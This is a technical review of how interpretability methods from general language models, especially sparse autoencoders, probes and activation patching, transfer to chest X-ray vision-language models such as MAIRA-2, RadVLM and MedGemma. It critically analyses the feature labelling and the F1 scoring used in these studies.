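# Mechanistic interpretability of medical vision-language models: which general-purpose methods transfer

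## What are medical vision-language models, and what does mechanistic interpretability do with them?

Medical vision-language models (medical VLMs) are neural networks that relate clinical images to text. Some write a radiology report from a chest X-ray, some answer questions about a scan, and some only score how well a sentence fits an image. Researchers focus mostly on chest X-rays because hospitals take so many of them and large public collections pair them with radiologists' reports.

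Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how such networks compute their outputs. It tries to identify which internal quantities represent a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or a pacemaker, and which of them the output depends on. Researchers developed most of its methods on general-purpose language models. The main reason to expect these methods to carry over to radiology models is that the architectures are similar.

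### From X-ray to report

Most report-writing models follow the design of LLaVA, a general-purpose model from 2023 that joined an existing image encoder to an existing language model. One example is MAIRA-2, a chest X-ray model from Microsoft Research (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024). It takes the X-ray as a square of 518 by 518 pixels. The image encoder, a transformer with 87 million parameters, divides the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and returns one vector for each of the 1,369 patches. The language decoder can't process these vectors directly, so a small network called the adapter (in MAIRA-2, a multilayer perceptron with four layers) maps each one to a vector of 4,096 numbers, the format the decoder uses for words. Image patches and words then have the same format, and both are called tokens.

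The prompt contains both image and text tokens. The image tokens sit in a row where the picture belongs, and the text tokens around them give the reason for the examination, the technique and the instruction. MAIRA-2 can also take a side view, the patient's previous X-ray and the previous report, so the sequences get long. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 3,358 tokens per case, including the findings text.

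The language decoder has 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters, which began as those of Vicuna, a general-purpose chatbot. It computes a probability for every possible next token, writes one, appends it to the sequence and starts again until the report is complete. Deperrois, Matsuo and colleagues (2025), in *RadVLM*, write this for their own X-ray model as a product over the tokens x₁ to x_L of the answer:

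p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(xᵢ | image tokens, question tokens, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the image and on the words so far, and nothing in the formula fixes how much each contributes. After "no focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or", the word "pneumothorax" is a safe bet for almost any patient, with or without a picture. Fluent text is therefore weak evidence that the decoder used the image. It is also weak evidence of accuracy. On test cases from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection from one Boston hospital, Bannur and colleagues found support in the radiologist's report for only 52.9% of the sentences that MAIRA-2 wrote. (The measure is harsh, since a true remark that the radiologist left out also counts as unsupported.)

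Contrastive models, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known, score how similar an image and a text are, but don't generate text. An image encoder and a text encoder map their inputs into a shared space, and training pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The similarity scores can be used to search for images or to decide whether "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax" fits an X-ray better. *MedCLIP* (2022) describes two obstacles to training such models for medicine. First, CLIP learned from 400 million pairs, orders of magnitude more than all public medical collections combined. Second, the usual training treats every other patient's report as a mismatch, though the reports of two patients with the same disease may fit both X-rays. MedCLIP therefore decouples images from texts, so that training no longer depends on the original pairs.

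The two designs overlap because report-writing models often use an image encoder trained contrastively. A study of such an encoder is therefore also a study of one component of a larger system.

### The models and their general-purpose parents

Nearly every medical VLM is a retrained general model, but developers vary widely in how much of the original they change. MAIRA-2's developers froze the image encoder and trained the adapter and decoder on 510,848 examples from 226,077 patients. LLaVA-Rad starts from the same decoder, Vicuna, but Zambrano Chaves, Huang and colleagues (2024) changed it less in *Towards a clinically accessible radiology multimodal model*. They trained an X-ray encoder on 697,435 image-report pairs, then trained the adapter alone, and finally tuned the decoder with LoRA, which learns small additions to the weights and leaves the originals unchanged.

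RadVLM's developers instead trained every part of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which combines the SigLIP image encoder with the Qwen2 language model, on about 1.02 million image-instruction pairs. In *A Reasoning-Enabled Vision–Language Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also fully retrained a general model, the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to create CheXOne. They trained it on 14.7 million samples and then used reinforcement learning. CheXOne writes out a reasoning trace along with its answer.

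MedGemma covers more of medicine. It keeps the architecture of Google's open model Gemma 3, according to Google Research and Google DeepMind's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). The developers first retrained the image encoder on a mix of its original data and more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, nearly all of them patches of pathology slides. The medical pairs had a weight of 2% in that mix. The developers then continued training the decoder with medical images weighted at 10%, and finished with distillation from a larger model and reinforcement learning. MedGemma 1.5, described in *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), keeps the architecture and adds data for CT and MRI volumes and whole pathology slides. *Hulu-Med* (2025) joins a SigLIP-based encoder to a language decoder in one system that handles text, 2D images, 3D volumes and video.

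A decoder adapted with LoRA presumably stays closer to its parent model than a fully retrained one, but we can't confirm this from the training method alone. How close it stays matters for anyone hoping to reuse an interpretability tool built for the parent.

### Directions inside the decoder

The decoder keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. Each layer adds updates to this vector from two kinds of component. Feed-forward networks work on one position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. When the model is about to write "effusion", for example, a head forms a weighted average of vectors computed from earlier positions, including those of image tokens. In a LLaVA-type model, attention is the only way for information from the image to reach the text. LLaVA-Rad's decoder has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so 1,024 heads could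 carry that information.

Most work in the field assumes that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, and that a concept is present to the extent that the vector points in that direction. The simplest test is a linear probe. The researcher collects activations from the frozen model, labels them (effusion, no effusion) and fits weights w and a bias b so that the sign of w·h + b, where h is the activation, separates the groups. A good fit means that the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but the model may not use it. Probes also need labels for every concept, which Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) call the method's main drawback in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*.

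Looking at single neurons instead does not help much, because a network has more concepts to represent than neurons and stores them in overlapping combinations, which is called superposition. In *Beyond Explainability*, Khosravi gives the example of a neuron in an X-ray model that responds to both pneumothorax and pleural effusion.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the overlap without labels. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the classical form, which Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, lay out for a medical audience, the encoder turns the activation h into a list of feature strengths f, the decoder turns f back into an approximation ĥ, and training minimises a loss with two terms:

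f = σ(E h + b)

ĥ = D f + c

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖f‖₁

E and D are matrices, b and c are offsets, and σ sets negative values to zero. The list f is longer than h. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes the sum of the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero, and α sets their relative weight. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary.

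Suppose, as a toy example, that the residual stream had only two numbers and had to represent three concepts: effusion along (1, 0), pacemaker along (−0.5, 0.87) and comparison with an earlier film along (−0.5, −0.87). The first number changes with all three concepts, so we can't interpret it by itself. Let the columns of D and the rows of E both be these three directions, with no offsets, and let α be 0.1.

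An activation of (2, 0), which is effusion at strength 2, gives 2, −1 and −1 before σ and (2, 0, 0) after it. The reconstruction is exact and the loss is 0.2. If effusion and pacemaker are both present at strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73), the code is (1, 1, 0), and the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.87). The SAE finds the right concepts but at half their strength, and the loss is 1.2. It can accurately recover concepts with overlapping directions only when few are active at once, an assumption built into the sparsity term.

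Real dictionaries are far larger than the toy one. Bouzid and colleagues trained theirs on the residual stream of MAIRA-2 at layer 15, where it expands 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features. Instead of the penalty, they used a rule that keeps 256 features active on average. Features in a real dictionary start without names, so a second model, the explainer model, proposes a label for each feature from examples on which it is active. A detection score then measures how well the label predicts activity on new examples. A dictionary also covers only the layer it was trained on. Metzger and colleagues stress that it shows one stage of processing and does not explain the model's reasoning from end to end.

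### Interventions, and the difference from a heat map

Probes and dictionaries describe what is present in a model's activations. To learn what affects the output, researchers change the model's internals. Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another, for instance from a case with an effusion into a case without one, to see whether the output changes. Ablation sets a feature or an attention head to zero or near zero to see what depends on it. Steering adds to or rescales activations while the model generates text, to push the output towards or away from a concept.

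Khosravi retells a medical example from Anthropic's work on a text model. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and asked the model which other symptom to inquire about. The model suggested visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed a feature for preeclampsia, it instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts. This intervention justifies the claim that the feature affected the model's suggestion, at least for that prompt, whereas a correlation between the feature and the diagnosis would not have.

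Radiologists are more likely to have seen a heat map, an overlay that marks the image regions with the most influence on an output. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues made heat maps for LLaVA-Rad by plotting its attention weights on the 37 by 37 grid of image patches. Different heads and layers highlighted different regions. Averaging the heads of the 20th layer usually gave the most sensible-looking map, but choosing a layer on that basis biases the result toward what the analyst expects to see. Heat maps also show where the influential regions are, but not which features in them matter. As Khosravi points out, a highlighted hip joint could reflect the width of the joint space or the shape of the femoral head. Some heat-map methods also produce equally convincing pictures for networks with random weights, which is a problem for explanations meant for clinical use.

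A written reasoning trace, such as CheXOne's, is additional model output. Zhang and colleagues report that CheXOne's traces were factually sound and causally supported its answers, but Metzger and colleagues doubt that a model's written reasoning reliably reflects what went into its answer. Internal measurements could in principle determine which view is correct in a given case.

### Three things that may transfer

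Whether a method transfers can be a question about its procedure, a trained tool, or the meaning of the features it finds, and the answers can differ. Researchers transfer the procedure when they train a new SAE on a medical model using the recipe that worked on a general one, as Bouzid and colleagues did for MAIRA-2 with an open-source training library. They transfer a trained tool when they apply a general model's existing dictionary to its medical descendant. MedGemma keeps Gemma 3's architecture, so its vectors have the right shape for a dictionary trained on Gemma 3. Whether a feature in that dictionary still means the same thing after medical training is an empirical question.

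In the remaining sense, what transfers is a finding about how models work. A method can work on a new kind of model and still give a different result. Tracing experiments on text models located factual recall in the feed-forward networks of the middle layers. Lin and colleagues report that the same kind of experiment on image generators found visual concepts spread across the layers of the denoising network. Their survey concludes that language-model methods extend to multimodal models with moderate adjustments, though extracting whole circuits (the subnetworks responsible for a task) from multimodal models was still an open problem.

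Researchers also assume that some findings about general-purpose models hold for medical ones. Bouzid and colleagues chose layer 15 of MAIRA-2 because earlier work on language models had suggested that abstract features are most prominent in the middle layers. This is a reasonable starting point, but a dictionary from one layer cannot show whether another layer would have been better.

### What the general-purpose procedures take for granted

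All of these techniques need open weights, since commercial interfaces don't let researchers record or alter activations. The models from MAIRA-2 to MedGemma have open weights, but others, such as Google's larger Med-PaLM M, do not. Findings from open models may or may not apply to these closed ones.

Data is a tighter constraint. Metzger and colleagues cite SAEs trained on tens of billions of activation tokens. The MAIRA-2 SAE was trained on 34.7 million, after its developers dropped repeated prompt text and all but the last token of each image. Without that filtering, the 158,555 MIMIC-CXR training cases would have yielded only about 530 million tokens, based on their average length. Developers can download more text for a general model, but collecting more radiology reports requires patients and permission.

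The explainer model must be able to interpret the examples it is given. A strong general-purpose model is good enough for features of ordinary text or photographs. For chest X-rays, Bouzid and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o but gave it only the text of each case, because published tests had cast doubt on how reliably that generation of models interprets the images. A feature that responds to something visible on the X-ray but not mentioned in the report would be hard to name from the text alone. Privacy can also limit the choice of model, and MedGemma's developers left OpenAI's o3 out of their MIMIC-CXR comparisons for that reason.

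Patching works best on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. Such pairs are easy to make in text, because changing a city's name in a sentence leaves the other words alone. The equivalent for an X-ray is a counterfactual image, the same chest with one finding added or removed, which is harder to make. An effusion, for example, hides the lung behind it and often comes with atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, so it is unclear how the rest of the image should look once the effusion is added or removed. Bouzid and colleagues say the small choice of models for generating counterfactual images, and for answering questions about chest X-rays, limited what they could do.

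## What does a sparse autoencoder find in a radiology report model?

Bouzid and colleagues had to work within these limits when they trained a dictionary on MAIRA-2 and used a language model to label its features. They presented the results at a workshop in July 2025. They took most of their method from work on general-purpose language models, but changed several parts of it to handle images or save money. Some of these changes affect what researchers can learn from the dictionary.

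### Which vectors the dictionary learned from

Bouzid and colleagues studied only layer 15, whereas teams working on large public language models have trained dictionaries for every layer.

The text of each MIMIC-CXR case included the radiologist's findings section, so the vectors come from MAIRA-2 processing a human report rather than generating its own. Researchers usually study language models on existing text too, but this is a limitation for a model that generates reports, because a feature that is active mainly when the model is about to generate a false finding might rarely be active on a radiologist's text.

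The team then filtered out most of the vectors. They dropped the fixed parts of the prompt, which is common practice for chatbots and other instruction-tuned models, and kept only the last token of each image, which was their own extension. In one case with three images, the two filters together cut the number of tokens from 4,348 to 176.

They chose the last token because the decoder reads from left to right. A vector in the middle of the image can only reflect the patches before it, so anyone labelling it would have to interpret part of a picture. The vector at the last position can contain information from the whole image, but it doesn't have to, because later text tokens can attend to any patch directly. If the decoder represents a small nodule only at the nodule's own patch, this dictionary will miss it.

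The filters left about 219 vectors per case, at most three of them from images. SAE training minimises average error, and features for such a small share of the data would reduce that error very little. The SAE's features therefore mostly represent report text, as processed by a model that has also received the image.

Microsoft Research's *Model Card for MAIRA-2-SAE* says instead that the filter excluded image tokens from the training data altogether, but the feature labels suggest that the paper's account is right. GPT-4o labelled two features as responding to the placeholder for an image in the text. Each was active at a little over 5,000 of 500,000 sampled positions, which is roughly the number of image positions such a sample should contain. These features may well respond to something in the image, but GPT-4o was given only the placeholder and couldn't identify what.

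Some work on general-purpose models also avoids image tokens. The SAEs in OX-PIXL's *MMDiff* collection, which include a set for a LLaVA-type model built on Llama 3.1, were trained with text-only masking.

### A nested dictionary, accidentally reversed

Bouzid and colleagues compared three kinds of SAE and chose the Matryoshka SAE because it reconstructed the vectors best. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced this design to correct a side effect of sparsity. An SAE scores better when it uses fewer features at once, so a large dictionary tends to replace general features with specific ones. In a radiology dictionary, a feature for pleural effusion might split into features for small, large, left and right effusions, with none left for effusion in general. The general feature might also remain but fail to respond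 to some effusions, which is called absorption. In a small model of children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a feature for female words that stopped responding to "Lily" once a larger dictionary had a separate feature for that name. Findings that often occur together, such as effusion and atelectasis, could also be merged into a single feature.

The Matryoshka SAE trains several dictionaries of increasing size inside one another. Its loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all of them:

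loss = Σₘ ‖h − (D⁽ᵐ⁾ f⁽ᵐ⁾ + c)‖² + α L_aux

Here f⁽ᵐ⁾ contains the strengths of the first m features, D⁽ᵐ⁾ contains their directions, and the sum runs over the nested sizes m. The first features have to reconstruct the vector alone, which pushes them towards general concepts, while later features can specialise. The auxiliary term L_aux revives dead features, which no longer activate, by training them on the remaining error.

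BatchTopK enforces sparsity by keeping the B × k largest strengths in a batch of B vectors and setting the others to zero, so a vector can use more or fewer than k features. With batches of 8,192 vectors and k = 256, the MAIRA-2 dictionary kept about 2.1 million of 134 million strengths per batch. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.

Bouzid and colleagues divided their 16,384 features into groups of one half, one quarter, one eighth and two sixteenths, but later noticed that they had put the groups in the wrong order, with the largest first. The smallest nested dictionary therefore had 8,192 features instead of 1,024, which leaves plenty of room to split concepts into narrower features before the nesting discourages splitting. The team thinks the mistake slightly reduced how interpretable the features are.

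On Gemma-2-2B, a general language model, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse than ordinary ones because of the extra constraint. On MAIRA-2 they reconstructed better, which the mistake may also explain. If the benchmark runs had the same reversed groups, the constraint would have been weak there too.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features in every training run. Retraining the MAIRA-2 dictionary might therefore produce a different list of clinical concepts from the same model.

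The team tried dictionaries 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the length of the vectors. The largest reconstructed best, but they chose 4 to limit the cost of having GPT-4o label every feature. They also tried allowing 32, 64, 128 and 256 features to be active at a time, and chose 256 because it gave the best reconstruction and the fewest dead features. Neither criterion measures whether a person can name the features. 256 is also high by general standards. The SAEs labelled in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) had fewer than 60 features active at a time. Allowing more active features makes reconstruction easier but relaxes the constraint that is supposed to separate the concepts.

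### Labels and their scores

For each feature, GPT-4o received 50 text examples, half with the feature inactive and half with its strength in the top tenth of its range. Each example contained the text up to a given position, the next 100 characters, and the feature's strength at that position, scaled from 0 to 9. GPT-4o had to give the shortest explanation that fit the examples.

Bouzid and colleagues adapted the procedure from Paulo and colleagues, who had found that labels based only on a feature's strongest examples tend to be concise and specific but miss much of its weaker activity. On MAIRA-2, Bouzid and colleagues got slightly better scores from the strongest examples than from a sample that included weaker ones. Their labels therefore describe what a feature responds to when it is most active, and it may respond to something else when it is less active.

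Detection scoring also comes from Paulo and colleagues. The judge (GPT-4o again) only has to predict whether the feature is active in a new example, not on which word. The original version tests each feature on 100 inactive examples and 100 active ones, with ten active examples from each tenth of the feature's activation range. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 labels. The detection scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with those ratings, which is decent agreement but far from enough to treat the two as interchangeable.

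The MAIRA-2 version also used 200 examples per feature, from patients whose cases were not used in the labelling, but it took the active examples only from the top fifth of the activation range. This makes the test easier, because judges miss weak activations more often than strong ones.

Bouzid and colleagues could label and score 16,299 of the 16,384 features. They report the scores as F1, which is 1 for a perfect judge. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. The best ones are quite specific:

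| What the label describes | F1 | Active positions (of 500,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical clips | 0.96 | 416 |
| Placement or removal of a chest tube | 0.94 | 1,365 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.94 | 258 |
| Central line with its exact position | 0.92 | 420 |
| Distance of a tube from a landmark such as the carina | 0.90 | 665 |
| The word "however" before a possible problem | 0.88 | 660 |
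| Tortuous or calcified aorta | 0.86 | 11,796 |
| "Possible" or "possibly" as a sign of uncertainty | 0.86 | 677 |

(For three of these the paper's main text gives slightly higher scores than its appendix, which is the source of the table: 0.96 for chest tubes, 0.93 for "however" and 0.89 for the aorta.)

Many of these concepts are more specific than the standard finding categories for chest X-rays, which is probably the study's most encouraging result. Two of the eight concern the radiologist's way of writing, and the other six could also be partly features of text. The chest tube feature, for example, could be responding to the words "chest tube" in the previous report rather than to the image, and we can't tell which from the score. Bouzid and colleagues then used 67 of the labelled features to steer MAIRA-2, with mixed success.

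The low-scoring labels mostly describe the task in general. Seventeen features share the label "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings" and a score of 0.50. Six more have nearly the same label and score 0.40. Some vague features are active at almost every position, including one at 99.3% of them.

The team also counted seven apparent repetitions among the 61 features that scored above 0.85, including two features for an elevated hemidiaphragm (one side of the diaphragm sitting too high). One of the two scored 0.97 but was active at only 159 of the 500,000 positions. A third feature with almost the same label scored 0.82 and was active at 14,739 positions. This looks like the splitting that the nested design was supposed to reduce. The three features could also be responding to differences that a text-only labeller can't detect, such as the shape of the diaphragm.

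### What the 0.5 and 0.75 marks mean

F1 combines precision P, the share of the judge's "active" answers that are correct, with recall R, the share of active examples that the judge finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the judge ignores the label and always answers "active". With 100 active and 100 inactive examples, half of its answers are correct and it identifies every active example, so its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. A judge that picks each answer with equal probability has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.5. Bouzid and colleagues call 0.5 random performance, which is correct for that judge but too low for one that answers "active" more often than "inactive".

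Their judge apparently did lean toward answering "active", since they found recall consistently higher than precision. Recall divides the number of active examples the judge found by 100, the total number of active examples, while precision divides it by the number of "active" answers. Recall is therefore higher exactly when the judge answers "active" more than 100 times out of 200. The chance level for such a judge is between 0.5 and 0.67, depending on how often it answers "active".

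This matters for the roughly 8,500 features between the two marks, because a judge could score as high as 0.67 without reading the label. One feature, active at 86.8% of positions, has a label about detailed comparison with prior images and scores exactly 0.67, so we can't infer from its score that the label is good.

The 0.75 mark is only a little above the constant judge's score. A judge with perfect recall can reach it with a precision of only 0.6, wrongly accepting about 67 of the 100 inactive examples. Some of the 288 features could have labels that loose. The scores in the table allow far fewer of these errors. At 0.94, for instance, the judge can't have accepted more than about 13 of the inactive examples.

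The 46% of features with an F1 below 0.5 is also hard to interpret, and it is not a count of meaningless features. F1 lies between precision and recall, so if recall is the higher of the two, precision must be below 0.5, which is worse than guessing on a balanced set. Thousands of labels are unlikely to mislead the judge like that. More likely, the pattern of high recall doesn't hold among the low scores, or some features had too few active examples for a balanced test (the team says this happened, though it didn't correlate with the score). A correct but narrow label can also score below 0.5, since a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 give an F1 of 0.45.

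A cutoff on accuracy would be better, because on a balanced set chance accuracy is 0.5 no matter how often the judge outputs yes. It is also easy to apply, because Microsoft Research published accuracy, precision and recall for each feature along with the labels.

### Is 1.8% a low share?

There is no good comparable figure for general models, so it is hard to judge whether this one is as low as it sounds. Bouzid and colleagues scored nearly all of their features, but they note that most studies score only a selected subset. Paulo and colleagues, for example, compared design choices on a testbed of just over 500 features, and van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, aimed for about 250 active features per experiment.

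Their results at least suggest that mediocre scores also occur outside radiology. For dictionaries of Pythia-160M, a small general language model, the mean detection score was between 0.655 and 0.688 on four text collections. The score is an AUC, the probability that the judge ranks a random active example above a random inactive one, and chance is 0.5. A mean AUC can't be converted into a share of features with an F1 above 0.75.

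Differences in procedure make any comparison less reliable. van der Ben and colleagues varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explainer model and the wording of the labels. They found that these choices together always accounted for more of the variance in scores than the type of SAE did. The text collection alone accounted for 50% of the variance in detection scores on Apertus-8B, the larger model they tested, while the type of SAE accounted for 11%. The ten or twenty best features on one random draw did not reliably overlap with the best on another.

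Sampling variation is a reason not to read much into which 61 features of MAIRA-2 passed 0.85. The choice of 200 test examples alone can shift accuracy by roughly three percentage points, and the choice of examples used for labelling can add to that. The chest tube feature would probably still score well with a different sample, but many features near a cutoff could cross it.

MAIRA-2's narrow subject probably lowered its scores as well. A general model's inactive examples can be about anything, so a judge can easily see that a label about chest tubes doesn't fit a recipe. MAIRA-2's inactive examples are all chest X-ray cases, and a label like "comparison with prior studies" fits a large share of them whether or not the feature is active. Taking active examples only from the top fifth raises the scores, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

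### Later dictionaries

Microsoft Research released three dictionaries for MAIRA-2, with 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 features, and labels for the two smaller ones. The model card warns that the dictionaries may reconstruct activations poorly on other datasets and can only reveal concepts that occur among one hospital's patients. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used them. They don't fit MAIRA-X, a newer system based on MAIRA-2's design, because its decoder uses vectors of a different length. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes this decoder, which has 13 billion parameters.

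*Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026) trained new dictionaries for LLaVA-Rad, CheXOne and a version of RadVLM built on Qwen3-VL-8B. Each dictionary has 32,768 features, with at most 64 active at a time, so it is far sparser than the MAIRA-2 dictionary. The team recorded the vectors while the models generated their own reports, which should make features of invented findings easier to catch. But they used much less data, with only 3,000 cases, chosen to include rare findings. Reports were capped at 512 tokens, so the generated text supplies at most about 1.5 million vectors per layer.

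They also chose features by their relation to report errors rather than by their labels. They first selected about 500 features per layer whose average strength differed most between the reports with the most errors and those with the fewest. They then set each feature to zero, had the model write reports for 100 held-out cases, and counted the errors with GREEN, an automatic score that compares a report with the radiologist's. This finds features that affect the report even if nobody can name them. At layer 16 of RadVLM, removing any one of 80 features reduced false findings but increased missed ones.

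Nooralahzadeh and colleagues examined where some of the influential features were active and found a mixture of clinical content and writing habits. Some responded to real findings and to the lists of absent findings at the end of a report. Two responded to stock phrases in normal reports, and one, active in only 43 of 9,951 cases, to repeated phrases.

They trained dictionaries at ten layers of RadVLM, and the results differed among the layers they screened. At layer 16, removing a feature reduced severity errors for 450 of the 500 candidates and increased them for 14, while the results at layer 8 were mixed. At layer 24, removing a feature increased false findings for 494 of 500 features. Studying only one layer of MAIRA-2 could therefore have given an incomplete picture. But the layer 24 result is suspiciously uniform. Each comparison uses the same 100 unmodified reports as its baseline,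 and if those happened to contain few false findings, almost any change to the model would look harmful.

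## Do image encoders for medicine contain nameable clinical features?

MAIRA-2's dictionary mostly describes report text. A dictionary trained on the image encoder avoids this problem because the encoder receives only pixels. If one of its features is active on X-rays with a pacemaker, the feature can't be responding to the word "pacemaker" in a previous report. But because the encoder doesn't process text, researchers have to find names for its features elsewhere.

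### A report assembled from image features

In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) took names for image features from radiologists' reports and used them to write new reports. Their system, SAE-Rad, builds on Rad-DINO, an image encoder trained on chest X-rays without text. Rad-DINO summarises each image in a class token, a single vector of 768 numbers. The team trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the class tokens of 239,931 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The SAE has 49,152 features, of which an average of 13.6 are active per image, and its reconstructions account for 84.3% of the variance in the class tokens.

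The SAE is a gated one. To avoid the weakened strengths of a classical SAE, it decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly:

f = 1[G h + b > 0] ⊙ σ(M h + b′)

The first factor is 1 for active features and 0 for all others, and the second gives the strengths. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each row of M is a rescaled row of G. The penalty applies only to the values inside the first factor, so it no longer directly reduces the strengths. On the same data, this design used fewer features per image than a recent ungated design (13.6 versus 15.7) and reconstructed the vectors better.

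To label a feature, the team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the reports, but not the images, for the ten X-rays on which the feature was most active, and asked what the reports had in common. The prompt told Claude to be as specific as possible, to join several elements with "and", and to avoid "or". These instructions can produce a label that includes findings missing from many of the reports. In the team's example, Claude counted an enlarged heart in seven of the ten reports and an abnormal aorta in only five, but labelled the feature as an enlarged heart in conjunction with an abnormal aorta.

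For a new X-ray, the system lists the labels of all features above a threshold, each with an importance score based on its strength, and Claude turns the list into a findings section. The system doesn't require fine-tuning a language model. Abdulaal and colleagues estimate that training costs $3.25, compared with $4,000 for MAIRA-2. Their very low estimate of the cost per report assumes that simple rules join the labels together, but Claude wrote the reports they tested.

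They scored the generated reports with several metrics. RadFact uses a language model to check each sentence of the generated report against the radiologist's report, and each sentence of the radiologist's report against the generated one. The CheXbert score compares the two reports on 14 standard categories, and BLEU-4 measures how much their wording overlaps.

| System | RadFact F1 | CheXbert macro F1 | BLEU-4 |
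|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the report for the closest training image | 30.0 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| CheXagent | 36.9 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| SAE-Rad | 37.2 | 34.3 | 1.9 |
| MAIRA-1 | 47.8 | 38.6 | 14.2 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 | 23.1 |

The team ran the specialised X-ray model CheXagent themselves and copied the MAIRA figures from the original papers. SAE-Rad reaches 82% of MAIRA-2's score on the standard categories and 74% of its score on RadFact. This is a good result for a system that compresses each X-ray into about 14 labels. The low BLEU-4 score is unsurprising, because SAE-Rad does not learn the Boston radiologists' writing style.

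However, some of the performance comes from text. Claude also receives the reason for the examination and up to three of the patient's earlier reports. In a smaller test on 60 X-rays, the RadFact F1 was 32.7 with neither, 35.2 with the reason for the examination, and 38.5 with the earlier reports as well. Nearly all of the gain was in recall, which rose from 28.2 to 39.8. One sample report mentions an aortic valve prosthesis and sternotomy wires and calls them consistent with the patient's surgical history. Both are visible on X-rays, but Claude could also have copied them from an earlier report. The finished report can therefore contain statements that no active feature supports. Abdulaal and colleagues describe SAE-Rad as verifiably faithful to the image encoder, which is fair for the list of active features but not necessarily for the whole report.

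Building a report from fixed labels has other limits. A label describes what ten other patients had in common, so the system can't state the exact position of a tube or the size of a nodule unless some feature happens to match it. Radiologists also routinely report negative findings, such as no pneumothorax, which Claude presumably has to infer from a label for a normal X-ray or from the lack of a pneumothorax label. If the SAE misses a small pneumothorax, the report may then state that there is none.

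A radiologist reviewed reports by SAE-Rad and CheXagent on ten X-rays without knowing which system had written which. The radiologist edited or deleted 45 of SAE-Rad's 59 sentences, and 3 of those had errors with a significant clinical impact. For CheXagent, the figures were 52 of 62 sentences and 8 significant errors. With one reader and ten patients, the difference between the systems could be due to chance, but the high rate of edits for both is less likely to be.

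### Features compared with raw neurons

SAE-Rad's scores depend on the encoder, the dictionary, the labels and Claude together, so we can't use them to judge how good the features are. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) measured the features directly and compared them with the encoder's own neurons. It trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on the 512-number vectors that MedCLIP's image encoder produces for images in CheXpert, a public collection of labelled chest X-rays. About 16 features are active per image. The reconstruction explains 98% of the variance, but 30% of the features are dead.

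They first checked whether MedCLIP's vectors add together as SAEs assume. They pasted two X-rays into opposite corners of a blank image and tried to reconstruct the combined image's vector as a weighted sum of the vectors for the separate X-rays. The weights averaged 0.49 each, and the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the real vector. This is encouraging, but the case that matters for a dictionary is one chest with two findings, which this experiment didn't test.

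Next they computed the correlation ρᵢⱼ between the strength of each feature i and the label for each finding j, and measured how concentrated the correlations are with an entropy:

pᵢⱼ = |ρᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |ρᵢₖ|

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

The test set had 200 images for each of 14 classes. The entropy is 0 if a feature correlates with only one class and log₂ 14, or 3.81, if it correlates equally with all of them. The average was 2.25 for the SAE features and 2.38 for the raw neurons, equivalent to an even spread over 4.8 and 5.2 classes, so the SAE improved the measure only slightly. Renzulli and colleagues also chose this SAE configuration because it had the lowest entropy on the same test set, which favours it in the comparison.

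Because the measure divides by the sum, it ignores how large the correlations are. A feature with a correlation of 0.02 with one class and 0 with the others would get a perfect score, while an ideal effusion feature would score worse because effusions often occur with atelectasis.

The team used the small, 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma to name the features. For each feature, the model was given 30 images, 15 from the top of the activation range and 15 from the middle, and generated a shared concept. MedGemma also did the detection scoring, on 30 active and 30 inactive images per feature, so the scores depend on how well it interprets X-rays. The dictionary yielded 21 distinct names with an accuracy of at least 70%, including "Right upper lobe consolidation with possible cavitation", compared with two for the raw neurons.

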